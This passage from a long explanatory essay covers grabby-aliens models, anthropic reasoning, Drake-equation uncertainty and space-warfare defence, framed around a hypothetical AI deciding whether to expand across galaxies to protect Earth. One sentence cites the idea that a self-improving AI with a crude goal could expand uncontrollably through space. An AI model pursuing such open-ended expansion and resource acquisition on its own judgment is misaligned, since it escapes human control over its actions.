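Slower guards make the useful region smaller still. If attackers travel at almost the speed of light, guards that average 99% of it can prevent attacks from up to 8.2 billion light years away. This distance falls to 7.3 billion light years at 80% and 5.5 billion at 50%. A sphere with a radius of 5.5 billion light years contains only a twenty-seventh of the reachable volume.

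A coasting probe slows down as space expands, so stopping to relaunch can extend its reach. In Armstrong's calculations for *Space races*, a probe launched at half the speed of light reaches about 4 billion light years if it only coasts, but about 7.5 billion if it stops every billion years and launches again using local resources. Each stop also gives the AI another outpost, though the machines there would have to rebuild a launcher without help from home.

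Expansion would take little energy, and leaving out the galaxies that can't affect the Earth would reduce the amount further. On Armstrong and Sandberg's assumptions, a complete Dyson swarm could send 420 antimatter probes to each of the 2 billion galaxies inside the return radius with about twelve hours of its output.

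## When would expanding aliens arrive, according to the grabby aliens model?

If expansion takes as few resources as Armstrong and Sandberg calculate, aliens could expand easily too, and some may have started long ago. How long the AI can safely wait depends on when they would get here. Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, estimate that humanity's descendants could meet expanding aliens in roughly 200 million to 2 billion years.

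The grabby aliens model describes "grabby" civilizations, which expand fast, last, visibly change the space they hold and stop new civilizations from arising there. Nobody has seen one. The argument that they exist starts with evolution and relies on the date at which humanity appeared.

### Why humanity looks early

Some of the transitions that led to humans may have been so unlikely that most planets would become uninhabitable before those transitions happened. The physicist Brandon Carter introduced this idea in 1983. Carter (2007), in *Five or six step scenario for evolution?*, describes such a transition, called a hard step, as "against the odds within the allowed time". Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2025), in *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life*, doubt that there were any hard steps, but list the most popular candidates: the origin of life,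 photosynthesis that releases oxygen, complex cells, animals and humans.

Suppose life has to pass two hard steps, each taking 100 billion years on average. In five billion years, either step alone would have about a 5% chance of happening. The chance of both is 5% of 5%, or 0.25%, but they also have to happen in the right order, which halves this to about 0.125%. Doubling the time to ten billion years quadruples the chance to about 0.5%.

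For n hard steps with average waits a₁, a₂ and so on, all much longer than the available time t, the chance of completing them is approximately

P(t) ≈ tⁿ / (n! × a₁ × a₂ × … × aₙ)

The chance grows as tⁿ however hard the steps are, because their difficulty appears only in the denominator. With six steps, a planet that stays habitable twice as long is 64 times as likely to produce a civilization, and one that stays habitable ten times as long is a million times as likely. Researchers use the same mathematics for cancer, which develops when one cell accumulates several rare mutations.

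This makes humanity look surprisingly early. About 95% of stars last longer than the Sun, and some dim ones last roughly two thousand times as long. If their planets stay habitable, nearly all civilizations should appear around these longer-lived stars in the distant future. Hanson and colleagues calculate that if some planets stay habitable for more than a trillion years and evolution needs at least two hard steps, humanity is among the first 1% of all civilizations that will ever appear.

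In the model, a deadline explains why humanity appeared so early. If grabby civilizations will soon fill the universe, most civilizations that would otherwise have evolved later never will. Any civilization that finds itself in empty space, as humanity does, must therefore have appeared before the deadline. *Grabby Aliens*, the model's website, puts the deadline within a few billion years.

### Fitting the three parameters

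The model has only three parameters: the power n, a rate constant that sets how soon grabby civilizations start to appear, and the speed at which they expand. A civilization can appear anywhere that no other has reached. It then expands in all directions, at the same speed as the others, until it meets a neighbour.

Hanson and colleagues estimate the power from the history of life. On the rare planets where every hard step succeeds in time, the steps tend to be evenly spaced, and the time left at the end is about as long as the gaps between them. Earth is habitable for about 5.4 billion years, so if e hard steps happened here, each gap should average 5.4/(e + 1) billion years. Complex life has about 1.1 billion years left, which implies about four steps. Life took only about 0.4 billion years to appear, which implies twelve or thirteen. Hanson and colleagues use a power of six and treat anything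 from three to twelve as plausible, which is a wide range given how strongly the power affects the model's results.

The grabby aliens model fits its rate constant to today's date. Humanity might soon produce a grabby civilization, so the model assumes that humanity is equally likely to fall anywhere in the order in which such civilizations appear. This is an anthropic assumption, and other ways of reasoning about humanity's place give different results. Today's date counts as evidence even if humanity never expands.

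Hanson and colleagues find that slowly expanding civilizations would usually be visible from a place like Earth. Since we see none, they infer that grabby civilizations expand at more than half the speed of light.

With these three numbers they simulate random births across space and discard any that fall inside territory someone already holds. The results are that:

- grabby civilizations already hold 40–50% of the universe's volume
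- each will eventually hold between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies, so they arise about once per million galaxies
- humanity's descendants could meet one in roughly 200 million to 2 billion years.

The estimate of one grabby civilization per million galaxies counts mostly small galaxies. The Milky Way has about a thousand times as many stars as the average galaxy in this count, so the estimate is equivalent to one for every thousand galaxies like ours. At the galaxy density that Hanson and colleagues use, there would be one grabby civilization for every cube of space about 800 million light years on a side.

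The model also implies that nearby quiet civilizations are unlikely unless very few of them ever turn grabby. With a power of six, we should expect at least one other civilization to have arisen in the Milky Way only if there are more than 10,000 quiet civilizations for every grabby one.

### Why the sky could look empty

Hanson and colleagues use a selection effect to explain why telescopes haven't found aliens, even if aliens hold almost half of the universe. We can only observe the universe from a place that aliens haven't reached.

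If a civilization began at a particular time, its light has since spread through a sphere, and its frontier, moving at speed s, has filled a smaller sphere inside that one. The ratio of the smaller volume to the larger is (s/c)³, where c is the speed of light. Of the civilizations that began at that time and are near enough for their light to have reached Earth, (s/c)³ is therefore the share whose frontier would have reached Earth too, if nobody blocked it. The expansion of space stretches both spheres equally, so it doesn't change the ratio.

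If expanding civilizations travel at half the speed of light, only one in eight of those in view would already be here. At 90% of the speed of light, 73% would be, and at 99%, 97% would. At such high speeds, anyone whose neighbourhood is still empty is unlikely to see an expander.

This is why Hanson and colleagues consider expansion speeds below about a third of the speed of light very unlikely. Even half the speed of light looks rather slow. In one of their worked examples, which uses that speed and a power of six, more than three quarters of new grabby civilizations would already be able to see another one.

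The empty sky can't show that fast expanders exist, because it would also look empty if there were none. The only evidence for them is how early humanity appeared. Still, because of the selection effect, the AI couldn't take much comfort from seeing no aliens. It would also get relatively little warning, because a fast frontier arrives soon after its light.

### How long would a civilization that stays at home have?

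The published contact dates assume that we expand too. Hanson and colleagues calculate when a frontier moving outwards from Earth would meet an alien frontier moving towards us at the same speed. If nobody leaves Earth, the aliens have to cross the whole distance, which takes twice as long.

The doubling applies to the model's own time scale, which adjusts for the expansion of the universe. In the main version of the model, the age of the universe is proportional to the cube of time on this scale. If the meeting would have come in 200 million years, a civilization that stayed at home would meet the aliens in about 400 million years. If it would have come in 2 billion years, they would arrive in about 4.2 billion.

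The table applies the same conversion to the two examples for which Hanson and colleagues give detailed figures. Each range covers the middle half of outcomes.

| Power and speed | Frontiers meet if we expand | Aliens arrive if we stay at home |
|---|---|---|
| Power 6, half the speed of light | 0.5 to 2.2 billion years | 1.0 to 4.7 billion years |
| Power 12, three quarters of the speed of light | 0.2 to 0.9 billion years | 0.4 to 1.8 billion years |

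The difference between the rows comes from the power. Speed doesn't affect the dates because the model is fitted to humanity's date rather than to a known distance, so halving everyone's speed also halves the typical distance between civilizations. With a higher power, civilizations arise closer together in time, so each has less time alone.

Some civilizations would meet their neighbours much sooner. In the first example, one in a hundred does so within 19 million years, or within about 38 million if it doesn't expand. Estimates of the longest waits are the least reliable because they come from cases in which humanity is one of the earliest civilizations, where Hanson and colleagues warn that their power law often fits poorly.

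For an AI that wants the Earth's forests and seas to last as long as possible, the Sun may be a more urgent problem than aliens. The Sun will probably make the Earth uninhabitable for complex life in about a billion years, which is earlier than much of the model's range of arrival times. The AI would then have to shield or move the planet whether or not aliens came. An AI that cares only about the next thousand years has almost nothing to fear from grabby aliens.

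If the model is right, grabby civilizations eventually fill nearly all of space, so an AI whose goals have no end date can't expect to be left alone by staying at home. For such an AI, the probability p that a hostile expander reaches the Earth depends mainly on whether the model is right and whether the arrivals would be hostile.

### Do dim stars and hard steps make humanity early?

The case for grabby aliens weakens if humanity isn't early, which could be true if planets around dim, long-lived stars are poor places for life. Many of these planets are probably tidally locked, with one side always facing the star, and they may suffer from flares or lose their atmospheres. Sandora (2019), in *Multiverse Predictions for Habitability*, reports a related argument that if the hard-steps model is correct, observers should rarely find themselves around a yellow star like the Sun, unless tidally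 locked planets are uninhabitable.

Hanson and colleagues reply that dim stars would have to be almost completely barren, not just much less hospitable, to remove the puzzle. They also think it would be a mistake to assume that advanced life must follow Earth's path, since ocean worlds, for example, would avoid many of the problems. Even if no planet stayed habitable for more than ten billion years, humanity would still be among the first 11% of civilizations, assuming six hard steps.

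But being in the first 11% is not much of a coincidence. The deadline removes the advantage that dim stars get from their long futures, but it leaves part of Sandora's puzzle unsolved because dim stars are still far more numerous. If their planets were equally suitable, the chance of finding ourselves around a star as short-lived as the Sun would be about one in twenty. This is some evidence that dim stars are less suitable, and therefore that humanity is less early than it looks.

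Mills and colleagues question whether the hard steps exist. The apparent evidence for them is that certain transitions seem to have happened only once. But Mills and colleagues suggest that a transition may have happened several times, with all but one of the resulting lineages dying out and leaving no trace, or that the first lineage to make it may have taken over the available habitat and prevented others from repeating it. Neither explanation requires the transition to be improbable.

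Mills and colleagues argue that evolution's slow pace could instead be due to slow changes to the planet. They estimate that people need more than half of today's atmospheric oxygen, and that the Earth has reliably had that much for only about the last 9% of its history. Humans could then have appeared late because the Earth couldn't have supported them earlier. The researchers present this as a testable alternative to the hard-steps model, not a disproof of it.

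Watson (2025), in *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions*, defends a smaller number of hard steps. He agrees that the environment caused long delays. Oxygen-producing photosynthesis, for instance, evolved roughly half a billion years before oxygen built up in the atmosphere. If delays totalling Δ follow the earlier steps, the last of n steps should happen on average at

(n × h + Δ) / (n + 1)

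where h is the planet's habitable lifetime. Humans appeared about 80% of the way through a lifetime of some 5.7 billion years. Without delays, the best fit is four steps. With 1.5 billion years of delays, it falls to between two and three, including the emergence of humans.

That is at or below the bottom of the range Hanson and colleagues consider plausible. It doesn't settle the matter, because they also allow for hard steps before the Earth formed or after the present, and they find that the power is usually higher for a whole galaxy than for one planet. With two or three steps, humanity still looks very early if planets can stay habitable for hundreds of billions of years, but its earliness is much less puzzling if they can't, so the two objections are stronger together than separately.

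Telescopes may be able to test this. If Mills and colleagues are right, oxygen-rich atmospheres should be common on Earth-like planets that are old enough. Watson expects astronomers to find almost none, although he cautions that oxygen can also build up without life.

If there were no hard steps, the AI wouldn't necessarily be safer from aliens. We would lose the main reason to believe in the deadline, but civilizations like ours would be more common, so there would be more potential expanders. We would then need another explanation for why we see no sign of aliens nearby, such as very few civilizations ever expanding.

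### Models without hard steps

Some models of cosmic expansion don't use hard steps at all. In *Homogeneous cosmology with aggressively expanding civilizations*, Olson treated the spread of life like bubbles forming and growing in a liquid that is starting to boil. The share of space that is still empty at time t is

g(t) = exp(−∫ f(t′) V(t′, t) dt′)

Here f is the rate at which expanding civilizations appear per unit volume, and V is the volume a civilization starting at time t′ would fill by time t. The integral is the expected number of civilizations that could have reached a typical point by t, and the exponential converts that number into the chance that none has.

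Olson based f on the number of Earth-like planets between 4.5 and 6 billion years old, and left out long-lived dim stars. *On the visible size and geometry of aggressively expanding civilizations* (2015), a later paper with a similar approach, finds that humanity is only slightly early even if nobody expands. Olson therefore works out what the universe would look like if expanding aliens existed, rather than using them to explain why humanity appeared when it did.

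Olson's default case assumes that one expanding civilization appears every billion years in a volume equal to 100 cubes, each a billion light years on a side. If each civilization spreads at half the speed of light, together they would fill about 88% of the universe by today. Olson chose the rate and speed for convenience and doesn't call them the most likely values. *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026), a review of ways to detect alien technology, says that the expanding civilizations in his model would typically be about a billion light years away.

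In the default case, a civilization that starts today ends up, on average, with as much space as a sphere about 420 million light years in radius. The earliest civilizations get hundreds of times as much. Olson suggests that an accident with a self-improving AI could cause such expansion, if the AI had a crude goal and no reason to stop at its own galaxy. So the aliens that an AI might be guarding against could themselves be AIs.

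The newest of these models, from Kipping's *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* (2026), is even simpler. It assumes that expansion starts at a constant rate per galaxy, and Kipping calculates how rare the starts must be to leave half of the universe empty today. He also argues that the criticism by Mills and colleagues has reduced the impact of the grabby aliens model.

| Model | When expanders appear | How many | Share of the universe filled today |
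|---|---|---|---|
| *Homogeneous cosmology with aggressively expanding civilizations*, default case | When Earth-like planets are 4.5 to 6 billion years old | One per billion years in 100 cubes a billion light years wide | 88% |
| Hanson and colleagues | At a rate that rises steeply with time | About one per million galaxies | 40–50% |
| Kipping, at a tenth of the speed of light | At a constant rate from 4.5 billion years after the Big Bang | One per million galaxies | 50%, by choice |
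| Kipping, near the speed of light | The same | One per billion galaxies | 50%, by choice |

At high speeds, Kipping's model fills a similar share of space to Hanson and colleagues' model with about a thousandth as many expanders. Most of the difference comes from when the expanders appear. If they appear at a constant rate, a few early ones have billions of years to spread. If the rate grows as a high power of time, most appear within a few billion years of one another and soon run into their neighbours.

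Over the next few billion years, Kipping's model gives a result similar to that of the grabby aliens model, though he doesn't predict an arrival date and warns against extending his model into the far future, when fewer stars will form. If exactly half of the universe is full today, his formula implies that expanders have an even chance of reaching a currently untouched planet within roughly the next 3 billion years. This figure depends heavily on the assumption that half of the universe is full. If expanders are much rarer than one per billion galaxies, the Earth could stay untouched for far longer, or forever.

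### Must expanders be visible and equally fast?

Hanson and colleagues assume that all grabby civilizations expand at the same speed, reasoning that competition favours the fastest and that space is much the same everywhere. Olson and Ord similarly assume in *Implications of a search for intergalactic civilizations* (2021) that all expanders travel at about the maximum practical speed.

Olson's earlier paper considers a type of civilization that spreads at only 1% of the speed of light but appears 100,000 times as often as a type that spreads at 50%. The space each type fills depends on how often it appears multiplied by the cube of its speed. The fast type is fifty times faster, which gives it an advantage of 125,000, but the slow type's frequency nearly offsets this. Slow expanders could therefore be a serious threat if they were common enough. But in Olson's example they soon become visible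 from almost everywhere, so the fact that we don't see any is evidence against them.

That evidence disappears if expanders are hard to see. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* disputes that they would be conspicuous, and argues that the grabby aliens model mainly limits how densely advanced civilizations can occupy space. Even aliens who eventually rebuild whole galaxies might be invisible at first. Olson considers probes that travel at 94% of the speed of light and take 800 million years to make visible changes where they land. In that case, aliens would have reached and transformed 98.8% of the universe by now, but people in the remaining space would have a 2.5% chance of being able to see any of it.

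Hanson and colleagues allow for the possibility that grabby civilizations change their territory only subtly. In that case, we could no longer infer their speed from the sky, and astronomers might find faint circular borders where alien territory begins. The predicted contact dates would not change, because they don't depend on speed. But the model does require that we would notice if we were already inside alien territory. If aliens could occupy the Solar System unnoticed, the AI couldn't use the model to work out when they would arrive, because they might already be here.

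## How likely is it that any rivals are within reach?

The grabby aliens model's dates matter only if expanders exist, and the AI would have to judge how likely that is without having seen any. If it started by estimating the average number of civilizations, the result could mislead it, because that average can be large even when the chance of being alone is high.

Suppose it is equally likely that life starts easily and the Milky Way has about 200 other civilizations, or that life hardly ever starts and the expected number is one in a million. The average number of other civilizations is then 100, but there is a 50% chance that we are alone in the Galaxy. If we would have had a 90% chance of noticing 200 neighbours, then having noticed none, we should raise the chance that we are alone to 91%, even though the average is still 18.

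### Estimating the chance of being alone

The Drake equation estimates the number of detectable civilizations in the Galaxy by multiplying seven factors, such as the rate of star formation and the fraction of suitable planets on which life starts. Researchers usually enter a single best guess for each factor, as if they were certain of it. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018) argue in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* that this is a mistake.

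A simplified example estimates the number of civilizations in the Galaxy by multiplying its 100 billion stars by nine factors. If every factor is exactly 0.1, the expected number is 100, and the chance of there being none is less than one in 10⁴³. If each factor is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 0.2, the average is still 100, but the chance of there being none rises to 21%, because several low factors together can make the product tiny. The median is then only about nine.

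For their real estimate, Sandberg and colleagues gave each factor a range based on current knowledge and repeatedly drew random values from those ranges. The origin of life had by far the widest range. They set its typical rate at one start per suitable planet, which is generous, but with a standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude. The average result was 27 million detectable civilizations in the Milky Way, and the median was 0.32. They then calculated how much different kinds of failure to detect civilizations should change the result.

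| Evidence taken into account | Chance we are alone in the Milky Way | Chance we are alone in the observable universe |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52% | 38% |
| No signals from 1,000 stars | 53% | 39% |
| Nobody within 59 light years | 57% | 42% |
| No galaxy-spanning civilization in 100,000 galaxies | 66% | 54% |
| No settlers have reached our part of the Galaxy | 99.6% | 85% |

The last row is the most relevant to defensive expansion, which depends on probes that can cross the Galaxy. Sandberg and colleagues note that the absence of settlers would be even stronger evidence if probes can also travel between galaxies. Yet even in this row, the average is about 700 million civilizations in the observable universe. An AI that relied on this average would be certain that other civilizations exist there, even though there is an 85% chance that none do.

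These figures assume that we would notice settlers. If we had a 20% chance of missing them, however many there were, the 85% would fall to about 68%. The figures also depend on the enormous uncertainty about how often life starts, and a narrower range of estimates could give a much lower chance of being alone. Moving the middle of the range matters less. Raising it by a factor of ten billion has only a minor effect, because so much of the range would still consist of very low rates.

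As a check, Sandberg and colleagues also drew each factor at random from estimates that other researchers had published. That gave a 30% chance that we are alone in the Galaxy and a 10% chance that we are alone in the observable universe, before accounting for the fact that we have detected no aliens. So even these more optimistic estimates leave a real chance that nobody else is there.

### Searches for engineered galaxies

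A civilization that used most of a galaxy's starlight would give off waste heat. The Ĝ survey of 2015 looked for this heat in about 100,000 galaxies. Sandberg and colleagues report that it found none in which a civilization was using more than 85% of the starlight, and that only a small subset were consistent with more than 50%.

If the galaxies were independent of one another, finding no such civilization in 100,000 of them would imply, with 95% confidence, that fewer than one galaxy in 33,000 has one. But expanders would take over whole regions, so neighbouring galaxies are not independent. The entire survey is only about as large as one of the smaller territories in the grabby aliens model, so finding none in it is weak evidence about whether any exist farther away.

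The search would also have missed anyone using, say, a tenth of the starlight. Sandberg and colleagues got the 54% in the table by assuming a 50% chance that galaxy-wide engineering is possible and that, if it is, 1% of civilizations would achieve it.

### Two ways to reason from our own existence

Philosophers disagree about whether our existence shows that civilizations are common. Estimates of how likely it is that rivals are within reach depend more on this disagreement than on anything telescopes have found so far.

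- Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), you should reason as if you were a random pick from all the observers who actually exist in some group, called the reference class.
- Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), you should reason as if you were a random pick from all the observers who might have existed. A possible universe with ten times as many observers in your situation therefore becomes ten times as likely.

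In the two-scenario example, the crowded scenario has 200 million times as many civilizations as the lonely one, so someone who accepts SIA multiplies the odds of the crowded scenario by 200 million. Seeing no aliens makes that scenario only ten times less likely, so it is still favored by 20 million to one. Someone who accepts SSA may see no reason to adjust the odds for the number of civilizations. If the universe is large enough, civilizations like ours exist somewhere in both scenarios, and the chance that we are alone in the Galaxy stays at 91%.

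SIA favors hypotheses on which civilizations are common, but they can't be so common that one would have taken the Galaxy before we evolved. Finnveden (2019) gives an example in *Quantifying anthropic effects on the Fermi paradox*, with 10²² stars in the observable universe. If one star in 10¹⁰ had a civilization, there would be a trillion civilizations, and at least one would almost certainly have reached us. If the rate were one in 10³⁰, we would almost certainly be alone, but SIA makes that rate ten billion times less likely than one in 10²⁰. One in 10²⁰ is therefore the most likely of the three, and it would mean about a hundred civilizations.

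*On the Likelihood of Observing Extragalactic Civilizations* derives a more exact version, which Olson published in 2020. Let λ be the expected number of expanders that would have reached a typical place by now. Olson begins by treating every order of magnitude as equally likely, so the initial probability is proportional to 1/λ. SIA multiplies this by λ, on the assumption that a universe with twice as many expanders also has twice as many civilizations like ours. The chance that none of the expanders has reached us is e^(−λ). Together these give

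(1/λ) × λ × e^(−λ) = e^(−λ)

The average of λ is then exactly one, so expanders should be about as common as they can be without making it surprising that we are still here.

It follows that the chance of at least one expander being visible from Earth is 1 − v³/c³, where v is the speed of expansion and c is the speed of light. This is 88% at 0.5c, 49% at 0.8c and only 3% at 0.99c. A deep search of the whole sky that found no expanders could therefore count against SIA, at least if expansion is slow. Olson and Ord propose this test in *Implications of a search for intergalactic civilizations*.

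Someone who accepts SIA would still expect rivals even after a search that found none. Olson's formula for that case implies that expanders would eventually leave only about 5% of the universe untouched if they travel at half the speed of light, and about 1% at 80%. But Olson calls SIA the weakest link in the argument because it draws so much certainty from so little evidence. A well-known thought experiment, the Presumptuous Philosopher, illustrates the same objection with a philosopher who trusts SIA so completely that he keeps betting on a universe full of life while experimental evidence against it piles up.

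### SIA and the chance of being stuck at home

Finnveden simulated the competition for space with probes that travel at 80% of the speed of light. Under SIA, by the time our probes arrived, other civilizations would on average hold 95% of the space the probes could reach. If we did not expand, other civilizations would later claim about two thirds of the remaining 5%.

But this assumes that at least one civilization in 10,000 expands, and SIA gives a very different answer without that assumption. If travel between galaxies is impossible, nearly every suitable planet could have a civilization like ours without any of them interfering with another. If it is possible, Finnveden's figures allow at most about one civilization for every 2.5 trillion planets, because otherwise one would probably have reached us. SIA could therefore favour a universe without intergalactic travel by more than a trillion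 to one. Finnveden credits Katja Grace with the inference that we will probably never leave the Solar System.

SIA supports the claim that aliens exist much more strongly than the claim that they can get here. An AI with working intergalactic probes could ignore universes where such travel is impossible, but it would still have to consider those where nearly every civilization dies out or stays at home.

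Finnveden doesn't accept SIA, but the post reaches the same practical conclusions by arguing that all our copies elsewhere make the same decisions we do, so our decisions matter more if there are many copies. This argument works for someone who wants the greatest total good across the universe, but not obviously for an AI that cares about one planet.

### What SSA implies

*Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model* (Tristan Cook, Center on Long-Term Risk, 2022) compares SIA and SSA in a model that allows for uncertainty about the number of hard steps, how long planets stay habitable, how many civilizations expand and how fast they travel. The table shows the chance that we are alone in the observable universe, given that we see no expanders. Cook used three starting views of how common civilizations are, and two reference classes for SSA.

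| Starting view | SIA | SSA, counting observers in civilizations that haven't expanded | SSA, counting all observers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civilizations are fairly common | under 0.1% | 64% | 68% |
| Middle view | under 0.1% | 85% | 89% |
| Civilizations are rare | under 0.1% | 92% | 95% |

The choice between SIA and SSA matters far more than the starting view. The SIA column also depends on Cook's assumption that at least 1% of civilizations expand.

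The middle column conflicts with Hanson and colleagues' conclusion that expanders are coming, even though Cook thinks they implicitly use the same kind of reasoning. Cook suggests that they switch reference classes partway through. To estimate the number of hard steps, they treat humanity as typical of civilizations on planets that stay habitable for about as long as Earth. To argue that humanity is early, they treat it as typical of all civilizations, including those around long-lived dim stars. If they used the larger class throughout, our early arrival would be evidence for fewer hard steps or shorter-lived planets, either of which would make humanity less early without the need for grabby aliens.

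This criticism depends on whether dim stars can support advanced life. When Cook assumed that the longest-lived habitable planets typically last 500 billion years, the chance of being alone fell from 85% to 58%. Under SSA, someone certain that such planets can support advanced life should expect expanders after all. So for an AI that accepts SSA, finding out whether anything lives around dim stars would be unusually useful for assessing the threat.

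### Should we expect to be grabby ourselves?

In *The Grabby Alien Observer Paradox*, Walter Barta (2023) objects to the grabby aliens model on different grounds. If expanders will fill most of the universe and last for billions of years, nearly all observers should live in their territory, and a random observer would almost certainly be an expander. Barta points out that if Hanson and colleagues find it suspicious that we don't live around a dim star, where most observers would otherwise be, they should also find it suspicious that we aren't grabby aliens.

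One reply is to count only observers whose civilization began on their own planet. Barta considers this arbitrary. If we may exclude grabby aliens because we know we aren't grabby aliens, we may also exclude the inhabitants of dim stars, and then our arrival no longer looks early. Another reply is that expanders might send out machines and leave their territory almost unpopulated. Barta answers that even very slow population growth would produce enormous numbers of inhabitants over so much space.

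The most important reply here is that the expanders may not be conscious. Barta finds this unappealing and thinks it would need an extraordinary explanation, though the paper lists unconscious artificial intelligence as one possibility. For an AI guarding a planet, this possibility isn't far-fetched. A fleet of unconscious probes would add no observers to the count, but it could dismantle the Earth as thoroughly as a conscious civilization could. The objection is therefore much weaker evidence against a future full of unconscious alien machines than against one full of conscious aliens.

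It also has no force against SIA, which counts only observers in our own situation and ignores how many grabby aliens there are.

### Would somebody else take the space anyway?

In *Longtermist implications of aliens Space-Faring Civilizations*, Riché (2025) proposes the Civ-Saturation Hypothesis, which holds that when we make decisions, we should assume that spacefaring civilizations will eventually claim most of the resources within our reach, whether or not humanity expands. Riché does not put a number on this. Finnveden's simulation would support the hypothesis strongly, since in it aliens would end up with about 98% of the reachable space if humanity did not expand. Under SSA, however, most of that space would probably stay empty.

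People who think about the long-term future are just as divided. Riché quotes the philosopher William MacAskill as saying that someone could reasonably put the chance of aliens settling our region at 90%. Ord replied that we are more likely to be alone in the part of the universe we can affect.

If the hypothesis is right, a galaxy that the AI leaves alone won't necessarily stay empty, which gives the AI more reason to claim it. But rivals would also claim many galaxies before the AI's probes arrived, and the AI couldn't keep them out of those.

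### What could a careful agent believe?

If the universe is infinite, aliens almost certainly exist somewhere, but nearly all of them are too far away to matter. The table lists separately the chance that anyone else is in the observable universe and the chance that an expander will eventually reach Earth if nobody stops it.

| Basis for the estimate | Someone else is in the observable universe | An expander eventually reaches the Earth |
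|---|---|---|
| Sandberg and colleagues, given that no settlers are here | 15% | at most about 13% |
| Cook, using SSA and counting civilizations that haven't expanded | 8–36% | no higher than that |
| SIA, if intergalactic travel is practical and some civilizations attempt it | over 99.9% | 95–99% |
| SIA, if it may be impossible | close to 100% | could be close to zero |

In the first row, the drop from 15% to 13% is a rough allowance for aliens too far away ever to get here. The drop is small because the number of civilizations is uncertain by so many orders of magnitude that making the region 22 times smaller hardly changes the chance that it contains one. The true figure could be well below 13%, since the aliens would also have to expand.

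An AI that has working intergalactic probes but isn't sure how to reason about its own existence might average the rows. If it gave SIA a 25% chance of being right, and put the chance of arrival at 95% under SIA and 15% otherwise, its overall estimate would be 35%. Anything from about 5% to 50% seems defensible. To go much higher, the AI would have to think SIA more likely right than wrong.

These are the chances that anyone, friendly or hostile, will ever arrive. Cook finds the chance of an arrival within the next thousand years negligible, even under SIA.

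## Would holding more space make home safer?

If aliens come, territory in other galaxies is worth having only if it makes Earth harder to harm. The share of the expected loss that this territory removes, r, depends on whether attackers or defenders have the advantage. War in space is defence-dominant if resources are much easier to hold than to take, and offence-dominant if the reverse is true.

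In *Space Warfare Seems Mostly Defense Dominant*, the AI researcher Beren Millidge (2025) argues in detail that space warfare mostly favours the defender. He imagines a war between the Milky Way and Andromeda in which each side controls the energy of its whole galaxy and has already invented every useful technology. The two sides have similar resources, and nothing travels faster than light.

### Beams, projectiles and invasion ships

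An attacker could build a Dyson swarm around every star in a galaxy and use the power for lasers. Millidge estimates that these could concentrate about 10³⁵ watts on a spot a few hundred kilometres in radius. Tearing the Earth apart takes around 10³² joules, so the beam would do it in about a millisecond, not the ten microseconds he gives. The target would get no warning, because no signal can travel faster than the beam.

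But the attacker has to aim using old information. Light from the Milky Way takes 2.5 million years to reach Andromeda, and the beam takes as long to come back. In those five million years, a space habitat that changed its speed by only one metre per second would drift about 1,000 times the Earth–Sun distance from its expected position. Covering every place it might be would take some 3 × 10¹⁷ shots. Stars and planets are much easier to predict, so Millidge advises a cautious civilization to avoid depending on them, extract the hydrogen from its stars, and spread itself over billions of habitats on irregular orbits.

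Projectiles launched at close to the speed of light can hit moving targets because they can search for them and steer as they approach. But the light from their launch arrives first, and could warn the defender. The longest possible warning, in years, is d × (c/v − 1), where d is the distance to the launch site in light-years, c is the speed of light and v is the projectile's speed.

| Launched from | At 90% of light speed | At 99% | At 99.9% |
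|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest star (4.2 light years) | 5.6 months | 15 days | 1.5 days |
| Andromeda (2.5 million light years) | 278,000 years | 25,000 years | 2,500 years |
| 100 million light years away | 11 million years | 1 million years | 100,000 years |

The actual warning time could be much shorter, since an attacker might hide the launch among its other activities. However, *Limits and Signatures of Relativistic Spaceflight* (2015) describes how such fast objects would scatter the faint microwave radiation that fills space, which might reveal them. According to the paper, collisions with stray matter may also rule out the very highest speeds, which would leave the defender the least warning.

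Millidge argues that a defender can use lasers to blind a projectile's sensors and push it slightly off course. The projectile will then almost certainly hit nothing, so the defender doesn't need to destroy it.

Invasion ships are the weakest of the three because they have to slow down. While they brake, their exhaust points at the defenders and could reveal them, possibly for thousands of years, and they arrive millions of light years from their supplies. Millidge expects them only after beams and projectiles have wrecked the defences. Small probes would be harder to detect than he allows. The 5 kg antimatter probe in Armstrong and Sandberg's plan has to lose about 3 × 10¹⁸ joules of kinetic energy. Over a thousand years of braking, that averages less than 100 megawatts, about the output of a small power station. A defender might not notice the probe until it started building.

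Millidge concludes that an attacker would lose more than it could gain by attacking a well-prepared galaxy. The defender's advantage grows with distance, and he thinks attack and defence are much more evenly balanced between neighbouring stars.

### The Earth can't scatter

Scattering is central to this defence. An AI that cares about Earth's forests can scatter its machines but not the forests, so it is much worse off than the civilizations Millidge describes.

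The usual meaning of defence dominance obscures this difference. In the comments on the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete* (2025), someone who thinks defence would probably win explains that whoever gets to resources first could keep them from others with little effort. But an attacker who only wants to destroy the resources, for example by burning forests, doesn't have to take them.

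Rob Wiblin, who presented Millidge's argument in a 2026 video for the careers organization 80,000 Hours, similarly concludes that humanity is as exposed as it could be, because it lives on one planet with a predictable orbit. He considers an attack in the next 1,000 years unlikely, because nobody has destroyed the Earth in the past billion years. He and Millidge both treat the Earth's survival as evidence that no hostile galaxy-wide civilization is nearby. That evidence is weaker than it looks, since nobody would be here to consider the question if the Earth had been destroyed.

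Could the physics of light protect the planet? *Is space warfare really defense-dominant?*, an anonymous critique of Millidge's essay, objects that beams spread. The radius of the spot is about

1.22 × λ × L / D

where λ is the wavelength, L the distance and D the width of the laser array. To hit a spot 300 km in radius from Andromeda with visible light, the array would have to be about a third as wide as the distance from the Earth to the Sun. That is thousands of times wider than Millidge suggests, though hundreds of times narrower than the critique claims.

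The objection is correct, but the beam would still burn the forests. With an array 5,000 km wide, the spot would be almost 3 million km in radius, and only five millionths of the beam would hit the Earth. If the attacker turned a third of just one star's light into a beam, the Earth would still receive about 3,600 times as much power as it gets from the Sun, and a minute of that would burn every forest on the side facing Andromeda. The wider spot would also make the Earth easier to hit.

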